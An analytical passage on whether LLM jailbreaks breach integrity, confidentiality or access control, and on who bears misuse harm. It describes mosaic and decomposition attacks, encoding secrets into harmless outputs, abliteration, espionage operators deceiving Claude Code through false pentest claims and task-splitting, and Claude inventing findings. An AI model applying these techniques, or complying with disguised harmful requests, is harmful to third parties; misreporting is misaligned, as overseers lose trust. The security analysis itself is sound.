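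The critic is right that a working recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous whether or not the model departed from its specification to provide it. If a developer released a model with no restrictions, users could do at least as much harm without ever committing an integrity violation. But security violations generally depend on rules in this way. Sharing a company's price list, for example, may be a leak only until the company publishes it. The objection shows that integrity does not measure harm, but not that a jailbreak leaves integrity intact. It applies equally to NIST's separate misuse goal, which also concerns getting around restrictions that a system's owner has imposed.

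The integrity reading is harder to apply when someone downloads a model, fine-tunes it to remove its refusals and runs it on their own computer. The model's answers are still outside P(x) under the original developer's rules, but this person is now both the deployer and the user, and the altered model does what they want. Whether this counts as an integrity attack depends on whether the developer's rules still apply to a copy the developer no longer controls.

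### Rules that change

The published rules change often, which makes them an unstable standard for the developer's intended behaviour. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision that emphasised users' freedom to explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". The company's release notes record four further updates between September 2025 and August 2026. The December 2025 update added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should refuse, among other things, violent immersive role-play. A 16-year-old who talked the model into a gory battle scene the next day was breaking a rule that had not existed in that form before the update. If a later edition dropped the rule, the same conversation would count as ordinary use.

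Each output can be judged by the rules in force when the model produced it, with P_t(x) denoting the outputs permitted at time t. An output that was once permitted can therefore become a violation after the rules change. Similarly, an employee whose access ends on Friday commits a breach by logging in on Monday, even with the same password and for the same reason.

However, the dates are harder to choose for a model than for a password, because OpenAI may publish a rule before it has trained any model to follow it. A user could then "violate" the new rule without getting past any safeguard. Similarly, Guo and Wolfe expect older models to score somewhat worse than newer ones, partly because the rules have changed since OpenAI trained them. For an attack, the fairer test is whether the developer had restricted the model in the relevant way when the user typed the prompt. The rules are still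 the standard under this test, but only once something in the system is designed to enforce them.

The seriousness of a violation also doesn't depend on how far the output strays. The cookery assistant could write a whole book of meat recipes, against its rule, without hurting any reader. A chemistry assistant might add one temperature to an otherwise permissible answer, and that could be the detail a poisoner needed. A defender can deal with this by assessing an output's harm separately from whether it was permissible, just as the spam game assigned different penalties to different errors. Changing one digit in a bank's records violates their integrity whether the digit is worth a pound or a million.

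### When every attack violates integrity

The remaining difficulty is the definition's breadth. Suppose the cookery site also forbids its assistant to reveal the system prompt. A visitor who extracts the prompt gets an output in T and outside P(x), so this privacy compromise is also an integrity violation. An outsider who plants text that makes the assistant send empty replies attacks availability, but the site didn't intend an empty reply to a request for lentil soup either. With enough rules in P(x), almost any attack that is visible in the output becomes an attack on integrity.

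Papernot and colleagues noted a similar overlap in much simpler systems, where integrity and availability attacks are closely related in both goal and method. The word "incorrect" limited what they counted as an integrity attack. An image classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign is wrong by any reasonable standard, and no one needs to consult the developer's policy to know it. The P(x) version replaces "incorrect" with "not permitted" because the beef stew recipe may be correct even though the developer didn't permit it. But under that definition, the leaked system prompt and the empty reply also count as integrity violations.

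Someone defending the integrity reading could accept the overlap, since Vassilev and colleagues already list prompt injection under all four of their goals. They do so because attackers can use the same technique for different purposes, whereas in the P(x) version a single attack with a single purpose would regularly fall under two goals. A priority rule would reduce the confusion by classifying an attack as a privacy compromise or an availability breakdown if it is one, and using integrity for the remaining prohibited outputs.

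A jailbreak counts as an integrity attack if integrity means that the model behaves as its developer intended. That definition is consistent, but it also covers an outsider tricking a search assistant into summarizing its sources falsely. To protect the search assistant's user, the developer tests whether the summary is accurate. For a request about nerve agents, the developer needs the opposite test, because an accurate answer is the failure. A security team could classify both attacks as integrity violations but would still have to plan for them separately.

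## Can a jailbreak count as a breach of confidentiality or access control?

A jailbreak might count as a breach of confidentiality, because it lets someone extract knowledge from the model that the developer wants to withhold from some users. For example, a chatbot's answer on how to make a nerve agent may be accurate, but the developer wants to restrict who can read it, much as an archivist does with a classified file.

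NIST's definition of a privacy compromise would cover a jailbreak if "restricted" information included everything the developer has told the model to withhold, not just information such as training data and weights. Treating a jailbreak as a breach of confidentiality has one advantage over treating it as a breach of integrity, because it can cover someone who learns prohibited information without ever receiving a prohibited answer.

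### A prize in one of eight boxes

Suppose a museum runs a treasure hunt with a prize hidden in one of eight boxes. The boxes are in two rooms, with two shelves in each room and two boxes on each shelf. A chat assistant has the prize's location in its system prompt. It may give hints but must not reveal which box holds the prize.

A visitor who has no idea where to look gives each of the eight boxes a probability of 1/8. The visitor is missing log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, where one bit is what a yes-or-no answer supplies when both answers are equally likely. The visitor asks whether the prize is in the first room, which leaves four boxes, then whether it is on an upper shelf, which leaves two, and finally whether it is on the left. Any one of these answers alone would leave four boxes, but all three together identify the box with the prize.

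A filter that reads one answer at a time cannot prevent this without banning all such hints. The third answer reveals the secret only in combination with the earlier ones, and on its own it contains no more than the first. If the filter tracks the conversation, the visitor can start a new one for each question or have two friends ask the other questions. Selective refusal can also reveal an answer, because if the assistant declined only when the true answer was yes, the visitor could infer a yes from the refusal.

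*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of attack on a language model a mosaic prompt. One example is ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Its individual functions can be harmless, so a user can request them in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards. The paper also describes an extreme case in which a filter lets through only two outputs. The museum's visitor could tell the assistant to write "It is raining" if the prize is on an upper shelf and "It is sunny" if it isn't, and either answer would reach the filter as a remark about the weather. By repeating the trick, a user could in principle recover a forbidden text of any length, one binary digit at a time.

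Glukhov and colleagues prove that a filter must permit everything or nothing if it checks only outputs and has no information about which codes the user knows. They assume that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it, and that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes. For every permitted string, there is then some code that produces it from a forbidden one, so the filter cannot tell from the string alone whether it should be blocked.

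The proof describes a worst case, and it doesn't extend to filters that also read the input, where the instruction about the weather would be visible. Mosaic prompts can still get past those filters, but only if the user knows how the pieces fit together. As the paper points out, a model that will write any letter of the alphabet has not given away a recipe, because only someone who already had the recipe could put the letters in order. The treasure hunter needs to know much less, since a plan of the two rooms is enough to work out what to ask.

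### How much the answers leak

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of attacker in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. A security adversary, the group in which they place jailbreakers, tries to force a forbidden output from the model and either gets it or doesn't. This is much like the earlier test of whether f(x) lies outside P(x). An inferential adversary tries to learn something forbidden, and succeeds to the extent that the model's answers together increase the attacker's confidence in the forbidden conclusion.

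A jailbreak can succeed without breaching confidentiality, and the reverse is also possible. If the museum's visitor tricks the assistant into naming a box and it names the wrong one, the jailbreak has worked but the prize's location is still secret. The visitor who asked three permitted questions found the prize without a jailbreak.

To measure the second kind of success, take a question q whose correct answer is a\*. Let p(a\*|q) be the attacker's belief in that answer beforehand, and p(a\*|h,q) the belief after collecting a set of replies h. The impermissible information leakage is

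IIL = p(a\*|h,q) · log [ p(a\*|h,q) / p(a\*|q) ].

The logarithm measures how much the belief has grown. The factor in front of it gives less weight to growth that leaves the attacker unsure. Without it, a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 would count as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9. In the treasure hunt, with logarithms to base 2, a single hint raises the belief in the right box from 1/8 to 1/4 and leaks ¼ × 1 = 0.25 bits. All three hints raise it to 1 and leak 1 × 3 = 3 bits. A filter that assessed each hint separately would count only 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 bits, a quarter of the true figure.

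Glukhov and colleagues test the idea with a "decomposition attack". A small language model receives a forbidden question and writes three harmless-looking subquestions for a larger "victim" model. It extracts the useful information from the replies, writes three more subquestions, then answers the original question itself. The victim was Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, with filters on its inputs and outputs. The questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They kept only the questions that the filter classed as unsafe, 35 in biology and 64 in chemistry. For comparison, they adapted PAIR, an automated jailbreak in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until the other complies.

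| Attack | Attacking model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flagged exchanges per attack (biology / chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Mistral 7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Decomposition | Llama 8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| PAIR jailbreak | Mistral 7B | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| PAIR jailbreak | Llama 8B | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

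The figures after the ± signs are standard errors. Decomposition leaked more than the jailbreak in all four comparisons and set off the filters less often, although an attack typically took six exchanges. The difference in leakage was statistically significant in three comparisons but not for Mistral on chemistry (p = 0.317), so the paper's claim that its attack significantly outperforms PAIR is slightly too strong. The paper's suggested explanation is that PAIR must get past the filters and also obtain a clear answer to a question the filters exist to stop, whereas every subquestion can contribute some information. The test sets are small, and choosing the right option is much easier than making anything.

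### What a guarantee would cost

A developer who wants to guarantee secrecy has to limit the leakage an attacker can expect, whatever the attacker asks. For this purpose Glukhov and colleagues average over the replies the model might give and add up the leakage for every answer that would be impermissible to learn. If all eight boxes count, a hint that halves the possibilities is worth one full bit. Suppose a defence keeps the expected leakage of any single reply to at most ε. The expected leakage of k replies, to questions fixed in advance, is then at most

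kε + D,

where D allows for dependence between the replies. In the treasure hunt D is zero, because once the location is fixed, each hint is fixed too. With ε = 1 and k = 3 the bound is 3 bits, which is exactly what the visitor learns. Limiting what each reply can leak therefore protects the secret only if the developer also limits the number of replies.

Glukhov and colleagues construct a simple defence that returns the model's real reply with probability t and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty string. Because the choice is random, the visitor learns nothing from a non-answer. If the museum's assistant gives only yes-or-no answers and the museum will accept an expected leak of 0.1 bits per question, t has to be 0.1. Nine out of ten questions then go unanswered, so honest visitors get a tenth of the usual benefit. After thirty questions, the bound on the expected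 leak reaches 3 bits and no longer guarantees anything. They also prove more generally that any defence of this kind limits what well-meaning users can learn about closely related subjects.

They compare the situation with the early history of data privacy, when people deleted names from databases and found that combinations of the remaining details still identified individuals. Differential privacy was a response to that problem and involves the same trade-off.

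### When there is no secret

The prize's location, which is in the system prompt, is a real secret because only the museum's staff know it. But a chatbot's dangerous knowledge often comes from material that anyone can read, such as library books, so the developer can't keep it confidential.

The leakage measure partly allows for this, because it counts only what the attacker learns beyond what they already believed, so a chemist who already knows the answer gains nothing. But it doesn't exclude what the attacker could easily look up. In the experiments, the baseline was a small model answering without help from the victim model, so a fact on the first page of search results could count as a leak. To measure uplift, the baseline would have to include a search engine.

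Scattered public facts become more dangerous once someone selects and combines them, which is the idea behind the mosaic prompt. Defenders of the confidentiality reading can fairly point to this, and it explains why a developer might withhold a summary of published papers. But the developer would then be withholding expert labour, whereas confidentiality normally protects information that outsiders do not have.

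The confidentiality reading fails almost completely for abusive text, because someone who asks for a threatening letter may already know everything in it. The letter has no hidden answer a\* to reveal, so the leakage is zero or undefined. Glukhov and colleagues mention that people can assemble deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people) from individually acceptable outputs. The mosaic idea applies there, but the person assembling the deepfake learns nothing from it.

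### The same answer for different users

The trade-off between secrecy and usefulness is worst when a system has to treat everyone alike. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, August 2026) reported that many cyber defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. A developer can reduce these refusals by finding out who is asking, which leads to the other reading, in which a jailbreak breaches access control. The set of permitted outputs becomes P(x, u), where u is the user, so an output can be permitted for a verified security researcher and prohibited for everyone else.

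In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues argued that developers should treat the control of model outputs as a computer security problem rather than a matter of building better classifiers. They sketched a system based on two classic access-control models, Bell-LaPadula, which protects confidentiality, and Biba, which protects integrity. Every user, tool and file gets a security level, and a tool may carry out instructions only from someone at its own level or higher. They focused on integrity, which they considered the more practical concern in most settings, particularly where prompt injection is a risk.

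By 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were sorting users into levels. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two tiers for approved users, Blue for general defensive work and Red for advanced research such as developing exploits, which are working methods of attacking a software flaw. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), its general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced cyber requests. Blue access removes the filters around the model, but it raised the figure only to 2.0% because the model's trained refusals remained. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a further-trained version offered only in the Red tier, completed 95.0%.

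GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, is the first model OpenAI has placed at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Fortune (2026) reported that the small group with full access to these capabilities included the US government and companies that OpenAI declined to name. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Blue users would get access later, but the programme's help page has since restricted this to Blue users whose organisation has Red approval. Astra refuses less for them and for Red users, while OpenAI applies standard safeguards to everybody else. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, approved users also have to turn on a switch that is off by default, so the same person can be entitled to different answers to the same request from the same model, depending on whether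 the switch is on.

Anthropic's version is closer to pure access control. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. Fable is public, with safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted people and organisations. For cyber requests, a probe on the model's internal activity screens all of Fable's traffic, and a separate classifier helps decide whether to block exchanges the probe flags. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. Anthropic concludes that Fable is no more useful than Opus 4.8 for cyber tasks.

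Verified life scientists get access to Mythos through a separate programme. For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* went from one access level to three in an update of 6 October 2026 that covers Mythos 5.1. OpenAI requires customers in its Trusted Access Biology Program to warrant that their intake form answers are accurate.

### Does misuse become unauthorised use?

Under these arrangements, someone who jailbreaks Fable to get a working exploit obtains something Anthropic could have given a verified Mythos user. The text may be identical, but obtaining it is a violation because of who receives it. This resembles privilege escalation, in which an ordinary account gains an administrator's powers. "Unauthorised use" seems an accurate name for jailbreaking a model to get content with both legitimate and harmful uses, such as exploits.

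The resemblance is weaker in how the attack works. If a criminal steals a Red user's password, the system misidentifies the criminal as that user, and OpenAI guards against this by requiring hardware security keys for individual accounts. A jailbreaker logs in under their own name, and the system correctly identifies them as someone without clearance but misclassifies the content. A conventional file server can check a file's label before opening it, but a language model's answer doesn't exist until the model writes it, so the safeguards have to recognise restricted material from the conversation. Access control therefore still depends on a classifier, which people can still fool with a disguised request.

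Developers sometimes use the content of a request as evidence of who is asking. Anthropic lets every Fable user search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually ship software, because defenders tend to have the source code and attackers often don't. This is a sensible guess about authorisation, but it will block some honest researchers who have only the compiled program and allow some thieves who have stolen the source code.

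Access control also doesn't stop the treasure hunter, who was entitled to every hint. A Fable user could collect permitted answers and combine them into something that only a Mythos user should have. The best protection is to look at more than one exchange, and OpenAI reports that it has improved how its safeguards for Astra handle context across conversations. That helps against one person with many chats, but several people with separate accounts are harder to connect.

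Some content has no authorised users. Neither company describes an access tier that permits harassing a former partner, and OpenAI's ban on sexual content involving minors has no exception for verified adults. In these cases the rule doesn't depend on who the user is, and "unauthorised" means only that the developer has forbidden the output. One can still call this access control with an empty list of authorised people, just as a court can seal a record against everyone.

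Even where a jailbreak counts as unauthorised use, that label alone doesn't place it in the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Unauthorised use fit the triad poorly even before chatbot jailbreaks, as Howard and Longstaff recognised when they made exceptions for it. It breaches confidentiality if the user reads something secret, and integrity if the user alters something or if integrity includes obeying the owner's rules. Otherwise it remains an exception.

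### A verified user who does harm

Suppose a penetration tester, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, has Red access through an approved employer. The tester asks for an exploit against a client's server, then later uses it against a company that once fired the tester. The output was inside P(x, u) when the model produced it. The tester didn't bypass any safeguards, and the model, its filters and the login system all worked as OpenAI intended.

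OpenAI tries to cover this case by authorising only some uses of the access it grants. Approved users may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and the rules forbid activity "in excess of granted authorization". The tester has broken those terms, just as a hospital employee breaks the rules by using a valid password to look up a neighbour's medical file. But the hospital can record which file the employee opened. OpenAI can monitor the conversation, and may never see what the tester does with the exploit after copying it elsewhere.

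Permission is also hard to check at the time of the request, because the model usually has only the user's word for who owns the target. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify. Identity checks can confirm who the tester is and where they work, and legal attestations make lying riskier, but neither establishes what the tester intends to do later. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry additional misuse risks.

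OpenAI's policy defines the abuse it forbids as compromising "the integrity, confidentiality, or availability of an information system". The tester's crime fits this definition quite well if the system is the former employer's server rather than the language model. A verified biologist who poisons someone with a model's help has also broken the rules of an access programme, but the victim is a person rather than an information system.

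## Who is harmed when a language model is misused?

The penetration tester's former employer suffers the break-in, although it owns neither OpenAI's model nor an account on it. Security engineers usually begin with a threat model, which describes what needs protecting, who might attack it and how. They normally write it for the owner of the assets it covers, so if the asset is the language model, the former employer has no obvious place in the threat model.

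The triad's definitions often start from the owner too. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard, defines confidentiality as assurance that only authorised parties can access the system's data, algorithm and model, integrity as assurance that only they can modify the system, and availability as assurance that they can access it. The owner decides who is authorised, and people without authorisation appear in these definitions only as possible intruders.

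One of their attacks does harm a third party. In "reprogramming", someone sends a system specially made queries so that it performs a task its creator never intended. Researchers had made an image classifier count squares this way. In a more worrying scenario, still hypothetical when they wrote, the attacker sends captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, to the classifier behind an online photo service. The attacker then uses the answers to open spam accounts elsewhere. The websites with the captchas would suffer most, but Siva Kumar and colleagues classify the attack by its effect on the photo service, as a violation of integrity and availability.

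### Attackers and victims

The attacker can be a user of the system or an outsider, and can harm the owner, other users or third parties, who neither own nor use the system. In the table below, a person who logs in with a stolen account counts as an outsider.

| Attacker | Harm to the owner | Harm to other users | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Researchers copied a credit-risk model by querying it | Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay | Spies used Claude to break into other organisations |
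| Outsider | A network used Microsoft's image service without permission | The same network stole the access keys of Microsoft's customers | The same network made intimate images of celebrities |

According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, researchers copied a model hosted on a service called BigML in less than ten minutes, using 1,150 queries. This was a demonstration, so the harm to the model's owner was only potential. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned partly from its conversations on Twitter, and hostile conversations corrupted later ones with other people. Tay also embarrassed Microsoft, so the owner could be counted among those harmed as well.

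The cases in the columns for owners and users fit the triad fairly easily. Copying a model compromises privacy in the broad sense that machine learning researchers use, and corrupting Tay violated its integrity. The cases in the right-hand column are harder to fit, and they include most of the harm that people fear from jailbreaks.

### Espionage with Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

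The group built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and connected it to freely available hacking tools. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing an exploit. A human operator then took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack. In another, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, extracted password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords), created a hidden account for later access and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

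The operators got Claude to take part by claiming that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Their framework also divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, much as a mosaic prompt divides a forbidden question into permitted ones. Anthropic eventually noticed the sustained pattern of activity. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected.

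For those organisations, the attack was an ordinary breach. The intruders copied confidential data and altered systems by adding an account, so the organisations' security teams could describe everything that happened to them with the triad. Anthropic's service, by contrast, kept running, and Anthropic mentioned no theft of its own or its customers' data in its report. It had to investigate and add some new defences, and it may have lost some reputation.

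A defender of the triad can therefore classify this harm, like the penetration tester's, by what happened to the victims' computers rather than to Claude. That classification still leaves out people whom a user poisons or harasses.

GTG-1002 also needed accurate results from Claude, but Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work. The operators had to check its claims, which hindered the attack and gave the targets a little protection. Anthropic's account is limited because the company could see only the use of its own models. It also named none of the victims, so its figures are hard for others to check.

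### Stolen keys and celebrity images

In late July 2024, Microsoft found that somebody was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited content. An API key is a secret string that a customer's software sends with each request to identify the account. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a federal court in Virginia, alleges that a network stole keys from several customers and used them to make thousands of harmful images with DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, running on Microsoft's computers.

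Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* calls the network Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images. The main tool gave users a simple page for describing the image they wanted. It tried to stop Microsoft's service from rewriting their descriptions, which the service sometimes does when a word triggers a filter, and it told users when the service had rejected a description for breaking the content rules. According to the complaint, these features helped the network work out how to get past the filters.

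The network got past both the login and the content safeguards, and each breach harmed different people. Microsoft sued seven alleged users under placeholder names. It says four of them made non-consensual intimate images of celebrities, while the other three got in unlawfully but apparently made nothing that broke its terms of use. On this account, those three harmed only Microsoft and the customers whose keys they used. A paying customer who got the same images past the filters would have harmed the celebrities without stealing anything.

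Slides published by the NCSL, the association of US state legislatures, list as victims both the customers who lost keys and the women, minority groups, celebrities and children who appeared in abusive images.

The lawsuit could not address both groups equally. Microsoft relied on laws against computer fraud, racketeering, trademark abuse and the circumvention of copyright protection, along with trespass and interference with contracts. For the computer fraud claim, it alleged losses above $5,000 in a year, counting the cost of its investigation and the value of the services taken. That sum does not include the humiliation of the people shown in the images. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* reports that a court order allowed the company to seize the domains through which the network sold access, so the people shown may still have benefited. A security action on the owner's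 behalf could help third parties here because the attackers happened to need stolen keys.

### Grok and the missing break-in

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, could ask its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that a picture and a few words were enough to have Grok undress children or show them in sexualised positions. She reports that Grok generated at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images that spread on X.

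Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports figures from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December. People in "minimal attire" appeared in 53% of the images. Of those images, 81% showed people who appeared to be women, and 2% showed people whom Google's Gemini model judged to be 18 or younger. The 53% figure does not separate real people from invented ones or show who had consented, so it is not a count of abusive images.

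Microsoft says that making the images on its service "required deliberate efforts to bypass our safeguards". Vergnolle describes no comparable efforts with Grok, only simple text prompts. Her account suggests that much of the harm came from plain requests that Grok fulfilled. It does not establish that Grok had no safeguards, because Grok may have refused some requests and some users may have had to rephrase theirs.

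X did object to the use, at least afterwards. In a statement in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), the company warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. If X's rules already prohibited such images, the images fell outside the permitted outputs P(x) and could be called integrity violations. The stricter test is whether the developer had restricted the model when the user typed the prompt. By that test, many of the images did not result from an attack on Grok, because the users who made them did not bypass any restriction.

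A celebrity whom a Storm-2139 user digitally undressed with DALL·E and a teenager whom an X user digitally undressed with Grok have suffered the same kind of wrong, although only the first case involved a break-in. A taxonomy that counts misuse as an attack only when it defeats a safeguard will therefore miss part of the harm, whether or not the taxonomy includes a fourth attacker goal.

The Grok case also shows that the same person can be both a user and a third party. Someone whose holiday photo a stranger alters with Grok may have an X account herself. She is then a user of the platform but a third party to the stranger's exchange with Grok.

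### Harm through working features

Long before chatbots, some systems harmed strangers while working normally. An open mail relay, for example, is a server that forwards email from anyone to anyone. Running one was a normal courtesy on the early internet, but in the 1990s spammers began sending bulk mail through other people's relays, which disguised where it came from and shifted much of the work to the relay. The software still worked as designed, and the spam went to strangers' inboxes, though the relay's owner might notice a slow machine.

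Software engineers can plan for such harm by writing "misuse cases", which two Norwegian researchers, Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl, proposed around 2000. An ordinary use case describes how someone uses a system for its proper purpose, such as ordering a book from an online shop. A misuse case is a sequence of actions that will harm some stakeholder, not necessarily the system's owner, if the system lets a person complete it. A thief might order from the shop with somebody else's card, or a pupil might upload a classmate's photo to an image generator and ask for a nude. An engineer can write down the pupil's steps and look for a point at which to stop the pupil, without first deciding whether the result would violate integrity, availability or privacy.

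Trust and safety is the field that deals with harassment, fraud and child abuse material on internet platforms. People in the field commonly use "abuse" to mean harm that someone does through a product's working features. For example, a stalker who sends threats through a messaging app abuses it, even though the app delivers every message correctly. Stamos (2026), in *AI Safety Part I*, a lecture for a Stanford course on trust and safety, describes the cause of harm in misuse as "a human using AI as a tool" and gives deepfake fraud and AI-generated child abuse images as examples. Stamos, who used to run security at Facebook, adds that the trust and safety field has decades of practical experience with problems that AI safety researchers are only now discovering.

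In the same lecture he lists jailbreaks under AI security. The two placements are compatible if the jailbreak is the technique and the misuse is what the person does with the result. The Storm-2139 users did both, while a Grok user who typed a plain request only misused the model. Trust and safety teams would recognise the Grok case as abuse, because their definition doesn't require the user to have tricked the model.

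### Who pays for a safeguard

When the harm falls on strangers, the owner of a system may have little reason to prevent it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot safeguard costs its developer £100,000 a year, saves the developer £20,000 in complaints and investigations, and prevents £2 million in harm to people outside the company. The safeguard would have a net benefit of £1.92 million but leave the developer £80,000 worse off, so a developer that considered only its own losses would not add it.

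A classical threat model makes this mistake easy to make because it ranks threats by the damage to the owner's assets. An analyst who followed it would value the threat at £20,000 and recommend against spending £100,000 to stop it.

The developer does not need to bear all of the outsiders' harm to reach the right decision. If a share s of it comes back to the developer in some form, the safeguard pays for itself when

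20,000 + s × 2,000,000 ≥ 100,000,

which means that s must be at least 0.04, or 4%. Customers who leave after a scandal, victims who sue and regulators who impose fines can all return part of the harm to the company.

Open mail relays are an encouraging example. Many owners closed theirs after other administrators began publishing lists of open relays and refusing all mail from them. Owners who had ignored third parties' complaints about spam now had an availability problem, because their own email was bouncing.

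For AI-generated images, the law has begun to do something similar. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act. It examined whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content, including before major changes to its service, and had taken proper steps to keep people from seeing such content (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the invented example, a safeguard that lowered the yearly chance of an £18 million fine by half a percentage point would be worth another £90,000 to the developer, enough to justify the expense.

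That calculation depends on whether a fine is likely, and the evidence is mixed. In October 2026 Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had complied. If it finds grounds for a breach, it must still publish a provisional view and hear X's response before making a final decision. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The Commission's investigation was still open in December, when Vergnolle wrote that the US administration was pressing the EU to scale back enforcement.

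Vergnolle also found that X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service without mentioning Grok in any of them. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The value of a self-assessment depends on what the company decides to include, and a company whose own losses are small has a motive to assess its risks narrowly.

Regulation has nevertheless changed some behaviour in the Grok case before any fine. During the investigation, Ofcom found that users who had not proved their age could still see some pornography on X, and X tightened its controls. This failure was separate from the altered photographs, but X's response shows that the threat of a penalty can make a large company act. In November 2026, following the Crime and Policing Act 2026, Ofcom proposed that services remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report. It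 also wrote to more than 1,000 services about their duties. The EU's ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December.

Most of these duties concern platforms where people share images. They apply to X partly because it both distributes content and contains the chatbot that made it. A rule about removing posts would do little about a poison recipe that one user reads in a private chat. Damage to the developer's reputation is similarly limited when nobody learns of the misuse. Anthropic could trace GTG-1002's intrusions to particular accounts, but a poisoning victim's family may never learn that a chatbot helped the killer, so they can neither sue the developer nor warn others. The share of the harm that falls on the owner is probably largest for public images and smallest for dangerous information.

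### Can a model be safe on its own?

If the people at risk are outside the system, protecting the model may be the wrong place to start. In their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether a text does harm depends largely on who uses it, for what, and which other defences are in place. A model usually receives only the request. A fraudulent email can have the same wording as an honest one, and the fraud may lie in a link that the sender adds later. A model that refused to write every email a fraudster might use would be useless to honest businesses. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think many defences belong further along, for example in the recipient's mail filter, which can examine the link.

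The GTG-1002 campaign supports the argument. A security firm can legitimately scan a company's network with the company's permission, but a spy who does the same commits a crime. Claude could not verify the operators' story, and splitting the work into small tasks removed much of what might have raised suspicion. Anthropic recognised the campaign from its sustained activity, which is visible in an account's history rather than in a single answer. The eventual defence was outside the model but still within the developer's control.

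The argument is weaker for content that is harmful in nearly every context. A ban on sexualised images of children has no authorised exceptions, so the model can apply it regardless of who is asking. For images of adults, consent matters, but the model can refuse when there is no evidence of it. This would harm the few people who want nude pictures of themselves, but that harm is small compared with the harm to everyone else if the model complied. Grok's developer could have prevented a great deal of harm with such a restriction.

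A defender of safeguards can also argue that safeguards are useful if they reduce harm, even if they do not make the model safe in every setting. Refusing obviously harmful requests stops people who will not bother to disguise them. Other attackers may leave a record of failed attempts, which gives the developer some of the context that a single request lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a reason not to rely on the model alone, but it is compatible with training the model to refuse.

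Once downloaded, however, a model with public weights has only the safety training in those weights to prevent misuse, whereas a closed model can also have filters on the developer's servers, monitoring, limits on use and enforceable policies, Stamos points out. Users can remove the safety training. One method, "abliteration", compares a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, finds the direction in which the two differ and subtracts it from the weights. This takes minutes on a home computer with a suitable graphics card, and Stamos counted more than 5,200 models labelled as abliterated on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. A person who uses such a model to make a fake nude from a classmate's photo is the model's user and, in practice, its owner. The classmate is the only other party, and she will have to depend on the law, the school and the platforms where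 the picture might appear.

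## What did NIST add to its taxonomy in 2024, and what did it change in 2025?

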